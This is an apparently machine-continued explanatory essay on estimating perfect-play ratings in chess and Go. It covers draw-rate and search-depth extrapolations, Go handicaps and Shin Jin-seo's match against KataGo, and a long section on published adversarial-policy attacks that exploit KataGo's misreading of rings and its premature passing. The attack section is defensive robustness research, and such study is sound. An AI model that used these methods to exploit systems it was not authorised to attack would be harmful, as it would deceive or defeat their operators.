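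*God's Chess Rating* (Jeremy Rutman, 2021) plots the draw rates of humans and engines against their ratings. A straight line through the points reaches 100% draws at a rating of 5237. Rutman calls this "a stab at a lower bound" because he expects the curve to flatten as it approaches 100%, which would give the perfect player a higher rating.

A reader of Friedel's article on the limits of chess ratings reports using a similar method around 2010. He extrapolated the rise in draws between computers as their ratings and thinking time increased, and estimated a perfect player's rating at 3800. He now thinks it should be closer to 3700. The two estimates based on draw rates differ by about 1,500 points.

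Both estimates assume a stable relationship between draw rate and rating, but the draw rate also changes with the openings and the time limit. With games like Uski's, of which at least 98% were drawn, the curve would come close to a 100% draw rate long before a rating of 5237.

Rutman's line is also hard to reconcile with the Elo formula. According to the line, two players rated 5000 would draw nearly all their games with each other. Yet by the Elo formula, a player rated 5237 should score about 80% against either of them, which requires winning at least 59% of the games. This is possible if the perfect player sets much harder problems than an equal opponent does, but the random perfect player wouldn't do that.

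*How strong are computer chess players* extrapolates the size of rating gaps and predicts that top ratings will bunch together. In its example, one player beats another 12–0 with 123,765 draws, which gives a rating gap of about 0.03 points, even if one player is perfect and the other is not. If top engines can score almost evenly against a perfect player, which the article describes as plausible, the perfect player's rating is close to theirs, whatever theirs is.

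### Search depth and random moves

Another estimate comes from how much engines gain by looking further ahead. In 2013 Ferreira had the program Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at depths of 6 to 20 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). He estimated its rating at depth 20 as 2894 and found a gain of 66.3 points per extra half-move. If a game lasts 80 half-moves and the gain never shrinks, a search to the end of the game would give:

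2894 + (80 − 20) × 66.3 ≈ 6872

This result depends on the gain being constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. As draws become more common, a deeper search can prevent fewer losses and find fewer wins. The games also matched a program against a copy of itself. The deeper copy evaluates positions the same way as its opponent but searches further, so it may gain more than it would against a different engine.

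Random play gives an upper bound instead. Suppose a player chooses among 35 legal moves at random for 40 moves, and that only one move each time keeps the draw. The chance of choosing correctly throughout is (1/35)⁴⁰, and the reward is half a point:

expected score = ½ × (1/35)⁴⁰ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁶³

gap = 400 × log₁₀(1 / expected score) ≈ 24,825 points

In one tournament among deliberately odd chess programs, the random mover had a rating of 477, so the perfect player's rating would be at most about 25,300. A tighter bound comes from a "sensible" player that chooses at random among three reasonable moves, at least one of them correct. This player is at most 7,754 points below the perfect player. If Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, was stronger than the sensible player, the perfect player's rating is at most 2882 + 7,754, or about 10,600.

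All three calculations change greatly with the length of the game. Forty moves each is typical of humans, but Braun (2015) found an average of 64 in about four million games between computers:

| Method | 40 moves each | 64 moves each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deeper search | 6,900 | 10,100 |
| Sensible play | 10,600 | 15,200 |
| Random play | 25,300 | 40,100 |

Even 64 is only an average, and some seven-piece endings take over 500 moves to win. Searching 1,000 half-moves ahead, at 66.3 points per half-move, would give a rating of nearly 68,000. A perfect player could also prolong a game against a random player to give the random player more chances to make mistakes. The bounds from random and sensible play therefore hold only if the game ends within the assumed number of moves.

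They also apply the Elo formula to matches that would be too one-sided to measure the rating gap. *How strong are computer chess players* notes that a 20–0 score is consistent with any gap of 800 points or more. Testers would have to add up gaps along a chain of intermediate opponents, and the sum might not match the result of direct play. The starting figure of 477 is also doubtful, because the tournament that produced it rated Stockfish at only 2708, below many grandmasters.

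### Disagreements about chess and about definitions

The random perfect player might be 7 points above Stockfish while a best response is hundreds of points above it. These estimates are compatible because they describe different players. Ceilings of 3600 and 3800 are also compatible if both come from adding the same gap to ratings from different lists. More knowledge of chess wouldn't resolve either difference. Anyone giving a rating for perfect play has to specify how the player chooses between equally good moves, who its opponents are and which engine fixes the scale.

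Other differences concern chess itself. Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play. Nobody knows how many moves keep the draw in a typical position either, and that number determines how loose the bounds derived from random and sensible play are. It is also unclear how much engines would gain from searching far deeper than they do now.

Regan and Gerdes disagree about whether an informed opponent, starting from the normal position, can reach positions where an engine makes mistakes. An experiment could refute Regan's view but not confirm it. Regan said in 2017 that a player scoring over 90% against his randomised Stockfish would refute him. A score reliably above 75% would refute his newer premise, but only for the engine and time limit used in that match.

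## Estimating the distance to perfect play in Go from handicaps

Unlike chess, which has three possible results, Go ends with a score. Players count the territory they surround and the stones they capture, and the margin can be half a point or fifty points. Go also has a traditional handicap system, in which the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before the game begins. We can therefore measure a player's distance from perfect play as the number of stones, or points, that a perfect player could give them and still have an even game.

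### Turning stones into points

Moving first is worth about 7 points, judging by the komi that makes even games fair, though nobody has proved the exact figure. A player who passes on the first move goes from about 7 points ahead to about 7 behind, so a whole extra move is worth about 14. A "one-stone" handicap only means that Black moves first without paying komi. Each further stone is an extra move:

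value of n stones without komi ≈ 14n − 7 points

In *katago Handicap games*, a thread that Vargo started on the Go forum Life in 19x19, a contributor called gennan compared this formula with KataGo's own estimates:

| Handicap stones | Formula (points) | KataGo's estimate (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 21 | 20 |
| 3 | 35 | 34 |
| 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 6 | 77 | 74 |
| 9 | 119 | 115 |

From two stones up to 17, the two columns differ by less than 6%.

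Points have an advantage over Elo here because a perfect player loses exactly zero points. The value of a stone in Elo also changes with the players' strength, because stronger players are more likely to turn the same lead into a win. In *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI*, the forum contributor jlt (2022) estimates that a two-stone handicap without komi, which amounts to 1.5 full stones, is worth about 450 Elo between professionals, or 300 per stone. For KataGo, gennan calculated about 430 Elo per stone from how far the program's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell when Black passed on the first move.

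A move's loss in points is how much it reduces the margin that perfect play would produce from then on. Over a whole game between players A and B:

A's final lead = A's starting lead − A's losses + B's losses

As in the awari tests, a move can lose points without changing the winner.

### Guesses from before superhuman programs

Go players were guessing at the distance to perfect play long before a program could challenge a professional. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), a discussion on the Go wiki Sensei's Library, cites a passage from Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*. According to Wilcox, most estimates put God, meaning a perfect player, three ranks (three handicap stones) above the top professionals. He adds that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life on a game against God with fewer than four stones. The two figures may not conflict, since someone betting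 his life presumably wants more than an even chance of winning.

BobMyers then tried to calculate the distance. He assumed that professionals who analyse a finished game find a clear win for the loser about half the time. A player who had found those wins during the game would have scored 75%, which he converted to an advantage of about 1.5 stones. He guessed, with no measurement to support it, that God's advantage over professionals was three times as large, or 4.5 stones. Another participant objected that the winner could have improved on earlier moves too, so analysis finds a clear win for the loser much less often than that half.

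In a later forum post, Uberdude distinguishes a perfect player from a program trained to give handicaps to professionals. Such a program could set up the mistakes that professionals typically make and play unsound moves that they can't punish. He suggests that professionals are perhaps "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil", where the Devil is the handicap-trained program and is close to a best response to professional play.

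### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, taking a two-stone handicap. Few people thought he would win. KataGo had often beaten professionals who took three or four stones, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*, and The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought a human might need six. Shin chose two because he believed three would give him the advantage, as Son Min-ho reported in the Korea JoongAng Daily.

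The online Go platform Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards and gave it at most 20 seconds a move. It could examine 26,000 variations in that time, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. Shin had five hours, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, as Yangcheng Evening News reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

KataGo's second move in the first game was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought KataGo might have lost about a point with the move, but it made a month of his preparation useless. He resigned after 245 moves, when a computer estimate put him 28.8 points behind. In the second game he steered play into a standard corner sequence more than 50 moves long, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He won that game by 4.5 points. In the third he concentrated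 on territory, avoided large fights and won by 11.5 points.

Shin's starting lead depends on the komi, which the match reports do not give. With Korea's normal komi of 6.5, two stones would be worth only about 14 points. The reports put his lead at 17 to 18.5 points, which fits a game with little or no komi much better. Shin also said that in a future match he could keep the two-stone handicap and give KataGo two or three points, according to NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」*. That would make little sense if he had already been giving full komi. The winning margins end in a half, so White probably received half a point to prevent ties.

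Using the reported lead of 18.5 points:

game 2: 18.5 − 4.5 = 14 points

game 3: 18.5 − 11.5 = 7 points

If the two stones were really worth 17 points, the results would be 12.5 and 5.5, and if they were worth 20, they would be 15.5 and 8.5.

In each game, the change from Shin's starting lead to the final score equals the points Shin lost through his own moves minus the points KataGo lost through its moves. In the second game this difference was about 14 points, so Shin lost at least that many if the estimate of the starting lead is right. He lost 14 if KataGo played perfectly, but 54 if KataGo lost 40. The match therefore puts no upper limit on how many points KataGo lost, or on how many stones a perfect player could give KataGo.

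The figures of 14 and 7 points are flawed even as measures of the gap between Shin and KataGo, because they come only from the games that Shin won. Counting the first game as a loss by 28.8 points would add a net loss of 47 points and raise the average to about 23, more than the head start. That average isn't fair either, because a losing player takes risks that can make the margin much worse. In the games he won, Shin played very defensively and may have given up points on purpose to stay safe.

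Three games are also too few to estimate precisely how often Shin would win. Two wins out of three give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for his true winning rate. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

He also noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. A program that set more traps might win with a larger handicap even if it lost more points to a perfect opponent.

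### Estimates of KataGo's own losses

People have tried to estimate KataGo's distance from perfect play directly, mostly on forums and without formal review. The calculation by moha, in *Strength as error distribution* (2020), is the easiest to follow. It assumes that a player makes N moves in a game, that the losses on different moves are independent, and that the loss on each move follows an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and large ones rare. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, μ. Therefore:

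average total loss = N × μ

standard deviation of the total = √N × μ

average total loss = √N × standard deviation of the total

With 150 moves per player, √N is about 12. To find the standard deviation, moha changed the komi in KataGo's settings and found that two points changed its estimated chance of winning by about 12.5 percentage points. If both players' totals are roughly normally distributed, this gives each a standard deviation of 4.44 points:

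12 × 4.44 ≈ 53 points, or about 3.8 stones

The estimate describes KataGo with the few hundred visits per move it used in self-play training, far fewer than it had against Shin.

This estimate depends heavily on how the points lost per move are distributed. If KataGo played most moves perfectly and made occasional large errors, the standard deviation of a move's loss might be three times its mean, and the same calculation would give about 18 points instead of 53. Systematic errors could make the true distance larger, because if two copies of KataGo lose the same number of points in every game through a shared misunderstanding, those losses cancel and do not affect the chance of winning. moha also points out that the errors aren't really independent, because a player may misjudge a whole type of position.

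Other guesses in these threads range from less than one stone to nearly four. Friday9i, another contributor, compared KataGo with itself at different numbers of visits and estimated that perfect play was about 3.5 ranks above it. In the handicap thread, gennan assumed that a perfect player could barely give a strong program two stones. A third guess was that the best programs lose about 10 points per game.

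Adding up the points lost in recorded games seems more direct. A stronger program analyses the position before and after each move, and the tester adds up the drops in the estimated margin. One table in moha's thread lists a loss of about 100 points per game for AlphaGo Zero, an early self-taught program, based on KataGo's analysis. The table gives the real figure as 10, with a question mark.

A tenfold difference is possible because the judge makes errors too. Whenever it wrongly prefers another move, the tester records a loss that didn't happen. If these false losses average half a point per move, they add 75 points over 150 moves. The contributor moha warned against using a different program of similar strength as the judge, and found that results from eight games varied widely.

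Using the same program with more visits as the judge removes some of this noise, but the judge may repeat the program's systematic errors. In problem C.3, even a search of 200,000 visits did not show that KataGo's top-ranked move loses. The total can therefore be too high or too low.

Programs trained with AlphaZero's method may also give up points when they are ahead, because the method rewards winning regardless of the margin. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained a program for the 9×9 board to aim for high scores. They report superhuman play and fewer suboptimal moves. Such a program is better suited to counting lost points, though its moves can still differ from perfect play.

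### Newer programs against older ones

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 would need three stones for an even game against today's KataGo, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). NOWnews puts the gap at two to three stones. Both figures are informed guesses rather than match results. If three stones did make the game even, AlphaGo would lose about 35 more points per game than KataGo relative to perfect play, so it would lose at least about 35 points in total. As in Shin's match, this would set a minimum for the weaker player's losses but no maximum for the stronger player's.

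Handicap games also depend on skills that barely matter in even games. KataGo's developer explains on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that programs trained by AlphaZero's method begin to play very badly when every move looks almost certain to lose. KataGo plays better in these positions because it also optimizes for score.

The developer, who writes on the forum as lightvector, estimated that in three-stone matches, moving specific handicap training from one program to its opponent could change the result by 400 to 700 Elo without changing either program's strength in even games. According to gennan's calculation, this is worth about half a stone near the top of the scale. A newer program might therefore give an older one more stones because of better handicap training, without being any closer to perfect play.

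Handicaps may not add up along a chain of opponents. In single games, Vargo found that KataGo with 16,000 visits could give nine stones to the same network with almost no search, which could give nine to the old program GNU Go. Adding these suggests that KataGo could give GNU Go about 18 stones. When Vargo played them directly, KataGo won about half its games at 15 stones and about 20% at 17. This is weak evidence because the settings differed and there were few games. GNU Go also seemed stronger when it chose where to put its handicap stones, so the number of stones alone doesn't determine the size of the advantage.

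The same caution applies to combining these estimates with Shin's match. Two stones without komi amount to a gap of 1.5 full stones. If that handicap is about right between Shin and KataGo, and KataGo is two to four stones from perfect play, a perfect player would be roughly 3.5 to 5.5 stones above Shin. This is close to the old professional guesses, but most of the distance comes from forum estimates.

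### Small boards with known or nearly known results

On a small enough board, researchers can find the perfect result instead of estimating it. Erik van der Werf solved 5×5 Go by computer in 2002. With perfect play, Black starts in the centre and wins the whole board, a margin of 25 points. A tester can have a program play Black against the solution and measure how much of that margin it keeps. Handicap stones can't measure the distance to perfect play on this board, because Black already wins every point without them.

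The 7×7 board is harder. Several people have published attempts to analyse or solve it, and KataGo Opening Books' *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* compares their work with large collections of opening moves that KataGo has analysed. Where the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because the KataGo books are not a proof. The books also can't be used to test KataGo independently, since they could contain the same mistakes it makes in deep analysis.

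Results on either board are weak evidence about the full game. A 7×7 board has 49 points, while a full board has 361, enough room for several large fights at once that affect one another from far across the board. Programs also have known weaknesses in large fights.

### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron

The Igo Hatsuyoron is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. In it, huge groups race to capture each other with no margin for error, and early choices can matter 100 moves later. The task is to find the best possible score for both sides.

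As far as KataGo's developer knew in 2019, every program had failed on the problem, including a version of KataGo about as strong as the best open-source programs. He then trained that version for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its self-play games began from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. The training program kept adjusting the komi to KataGo's current estimate of fair komi, so a small loss of points could decide a game. He did not give KataGo the human solutions, though many games started from positions in them.

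It took KataGo until the last few days of training to rediscover one of the strangest moves that human analysts had found. It also suggested three new moves. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but with the new moves KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two. Even after training, its estimates in some variations were far off, and it sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

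Igo Hatsuyôron 120, a website devoted to the Go problem of that name, examines one variation in *Prof. Jeong SooHyun's Advice to Start the Endgame Early* (2022). With KataGo's help, its analysts found that Black wins this line by two points, not by three as in their 2015 solution. In a related line, the site reports, KataGo tried a desperate attack as White with a komi of 1 but chose the correct move with a higher komi. This is probably because White was losing anyway at the lower komi, so playing for the best score had no benefit. A count of KataGo's lost points at that komi would therefore include points it gave up in the attack.

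A weakness like the one in problem 120 would barely change a program's average loss over ordinary games. Suppose a program loses 10 points in a typical game, but once in a thousand games it completely misreads a position and loses another 50 points, which is more than a four-stone handicap is worth. That raises its average loss from 10 points to 10.05, a difference too small for any of the methods above to detect.

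## Training an opponent to defeat a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy against KataGo to find rare but serious weaknesses. Their main target was a 2022 KataGo network, the strongest with a reliable rating when they ran their experiments.

### What the attacker can query

The attacker can only place stones or pass during a game, like any other player, but it can also run KataGo's network on any position and read the move probabilities and estimated result. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, because the attacker can't see or change the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who runs a copy of a Go program has this access. KataGo's network stays fixed, so it doesn't learn from its losses.

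A player could also beat KataGo by being better at Go, for example by training a copy of it for longer. Wang and colleagues wanted to rule this out, so they recorded how much computation the attacker used and tested whether players weaker than KataGo could beat the attacker.

The researchers adapted AlphaZero's self-play method by having the attacker play against a fixed version of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The attacker's network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo. The attacker lost almost every game at first, but it could still learn something from a loss because KataGo's training software also trains a network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board.

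### How its search models KataGo

In an ordinary search, a Go program uses its own network to choose moves for both sides. The attacker instead uses KataGo's network on KataGo's turns, sampling each reply from the probabilities the network gives. On its own turns, it searches in the usual way.

Suppose an attacking move wins against every reply except one, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search would find that reply, concentrate on it and reject the attacking move. The attacker's search chooses replies according to the network's probabilities, so it tries that reply in only about one pass in 20 and estimates the move's chance of winning at roughly 95%.

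This calculation treats KataGo as if it played without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. They mostly used the simpler version, with 600 visits per move. Because its model of KataGo is inaccurate, the attacker sometimes loses games it was winning. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, including five in which it had reached a winning position. When the researchers made it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five.

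### The curriculum and its cost

The attacker first trained against an early, weak KataGo network without search. Whenever the attacker was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger network, until it had gone through eleven networks. Wang and colleagues then kept the last network and repeatedly increased its search, up to 131,072 visits per move. For most of these steps, the attacker had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

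Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the 15,881 days that Wang and colleagues estimate as a minimum for KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the share at 10% in a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, because they estimate KataGo's training at 21,681 days. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation by Wang and colleagues' estimate, won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

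The attacker played about one million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. The attacker's network is also much smaller than KataGo's and needs about 1/48 as much computation per position.

### The passing attack

The first successful attack took only 20 processor-days to train. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early.

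The attacker secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is dominant. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. But Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer programs use because the scoring is automatic. Under these rules, the scattered stones still count, and KataGo gets no points for empty areas that border them. The attacker does get points for its corner, where KataGo has no stones.

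A Go game ends when both players pass. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated after its last stone that it would win by 134.5 points on average. In 247 of them, it then passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost.

KataGo stopped losing to this attack when it used at least 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory, and with this rule it won all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a weakness in seki, a local standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, so a player with no other useful move should pass. A separately trained attacker learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched KataGo, although it lost to the original.

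### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched KataGo produced a second attack, which wins by capturing stones. A player captures a connected group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it.

The diagram shows a simplified version of the trap on part of a board. KataGo is White (O) and the attacker is Black (X). In this example, Black's outer stones connect to safe groups elsewhere.

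```
. X X X X X .
X O O O O O X
X O X X X O X
X O X b X O a
X O X X X O X
X O O O O O X
. X X X X X .
```

White's 16 stones form a ring with one liberty left, at a. If it is Black's turn, Black plays there and captures the whole ring. If it is White's turn, White can capture the eight black stones inside by playing at b, their only liberty. This gives the ring plenty of room to survive. Human players find this defence easily, but KataGo often treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it.

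Real traps take much longer to set up. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began building a small group that KataGo could surround. From move 74, the attacker gradually enclosed KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo could have saved them until move 189, and the researchers think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. In these games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

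David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information travels around the ring, making the ring seem to have many more liberties than it does. Wang and colleagues tested positions in which changing one stone broke the ring but left every group's safety unchanged. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently, and the differences inside the tested network were concentrated in a few channels of one layer. These results support the idea that rings cause the problem, but they don't show that the network counts liberties repeatedly.

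### Win rates, other programs and human attackers

The table gives the final attacker's results against the original KataGo, without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. The estimate is rough because it adds up rating gaps between several programs, but 4,096 visits is well above it. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour even on high-end home computers. The last result comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 58% to 84%.

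Without further training, the attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' replies with KataGo's network.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the online server KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the method against several programs, including FineArt, which is not open source.

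The expert even beat the KGS program after giving it a nine-stone handicap, whereas Shin Jin-seo, playing ordinary Go, received a two-stone handicap from KataGo. A handicap therefore doesn't measure a program's distance from perfect play unless the opponent's style of play is also specified.

### Amateurs beat the attacker

The attacker plays ordinary Go badly. A novice among the researchers beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. In more than 2,300 games on KGS, it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games it still predicted that its opponents would move like KataGo, which may have made it a little weaker.

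The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, so a single rating scale would have to place amateurs who beat the attacker far above KataGo, a superhuman program.

The attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the games were evenly split between the colours, a perfect player would have scored at least 50% on average, so:

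minimum exploitability at 4,096 visits = 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473

minimum exploitability at ten million visits = 0.5 − 0.28 = 0.22

Worst-case loss can be at most 0.5. It is nearly all-or-nothing in Go, so one weakness that an opponent can reliably reach is enough to bring KataGo's loss close to that maximum. The lower figure at ten million visits doesn't show that KataGo is harder to exploit, because a better attacker might win more often.

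The bound is a poor guide to how many points KataGo loses against normal opponents, because they don't spend 100 moves building a ring while falling far behind, and large rings are rare in normal games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness before, although professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019. Years of ordinary games are therefore poor evidence that a program has no such weakness.

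### Adding meaningless stones

The cyclic attacker has to reach its winning positions through play. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference. Each stone had to be in territory that one player already controlled, and it had to barely change the evaluation of a judge, a version of KataGo with 800 visits that received the best move from the original position as a hint.

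They then looked for positions where the added stones made a program choose a much worse move. At the threshold used in the table, the mistake had to lower the judge's estimate of the program's winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. The results come from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself:

| KataGo's visits | Games with a successful one-stone change | Games with a successful change of up to two stones |
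|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A game counts as a success if the researchers find even one such position. They had about 600,000 altered positions to choose from in an average game, so these percentages do not mean that KataGo misplays most altered positions. They also used far less search than Wang and colleagues, and the success rate was already falling at 50 visits.

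Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. The players could recognise all of KataGo's wrong moves as mistakes when it had played without search, and 70% when it had used search.

Lan and colleagues found that the network often relies too heavily on the most recent moves. When they also showed it the same position with the recent moves reordered and averaged the two results, the success rate of one-stone changes fell from 84% to 58%. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a bad move. An opponent who could force KataGo to play such moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a program into these positions, so their results do not bound exploitability.

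### Objections to the attack

Lan and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues' attack depends on unusual scoring, because KataGo would win the games under human rules. This is true of the passing attack but not of the cyclic attack, in which the opponent actually captures KataGo's stones. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules used in the games, received them as an input and had its optional settings for human-style play turned off. So the passing attack exposes a real failure at the game KataGo was set to play, but is little evidence of weakness in Go as people play it.

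More search often enabled KataGo to defend itself against the early version of the cyclic attacker. The researchers selected ten decisive positions that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them.

But the final attacker had trained against much deeper search and set longer traps. When it beat KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when the earlier attacker beat KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five. Because search had already failed in these positions, they don't show how often a billion visits would fail in general.

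Normal opponents can't query a fixed program for a million games, which matters for predicting everyday results. Exploitability, however, is defined against an opponent who knows the program completely. The human wins also show that once someone has found a weakness by studying one program, others can use it against programs they can't query. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning from its defeats might resist better, but they did not test this.

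### KataGo's own defence

Wu had already patched several of KataGo's weaknesses by hand. He added a separate calculation for ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early but neural networks often misread. He also gave the network each group's number of liberties and trained it on examples from a complicated opening called the flying dagger.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo with 1,600 visits won all 400 test games against the original attacker.

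Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the newer networks for another 1,155 processor-days. It won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. The defence made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness.

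Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on a network from December 2023. A new cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also found a different attack, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line that depends on capturing one in return. That capture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position, and in the meantime one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. A human could avoid this by not giving away the stones. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

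Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This attacker used larger, more elongated rings. A human expert could reproduce the attacks on the defended networks by hand.

### Repeated attack and defence

KataGo's official training had used only a small number of attack positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a stronger defence, starting from the 2022 network. They trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the latest attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play.

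After each round, KataGo with 16 or more visits could usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the attacker from the last round, which the final KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. All the attackers still used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A defence against one variation often didn't work against the next.

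Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. With less than 5% of the defended program's training computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. The attacker from the last round won 59% at 4,096 visits, so an evaluation that used only the new attacker could have made the defence seem much more successful than it was.

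Training on attacks made KataGo harder to exploit but weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the defended one, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

### Replacing the network

KataGo and most other strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. This design might have caused the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

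Their transformer program was weaker than KataGo, but they estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. One of its opponents, Ryan Li, played the flying dagger opening, a weakness that Wu had patched in KataGo. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the transformer program seems to have had the same weakness, since its training did not include Wu's examples.

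The transformer program was also vulnerable to rings. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that it doesn't create. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would do better.

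The table compares the attacks on each defence. The last column gives the computation used to train the attacker as a share of the computation used to train its target. The attacker's figure includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from. Dashes mark settings without a reported result.

| Target | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
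| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo May 2023 | Cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separate attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
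| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure of 467% reflects its short training. Adapting the existing attacker to it took less computation than training the transformer itself.

Each network faced a different attacker, so the rising win rates between May 2023 and May 2024 don't show that KataGo became easier to exploit. It is also unclear from these tests whether the version that played Shin in July 2026 has the same weakness, because the newest network in the study was more than two years old by then. Shin's match doesn't show whether it does either, because he was trying to win by ordinary means.

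## Testing whether more training and search close the gap

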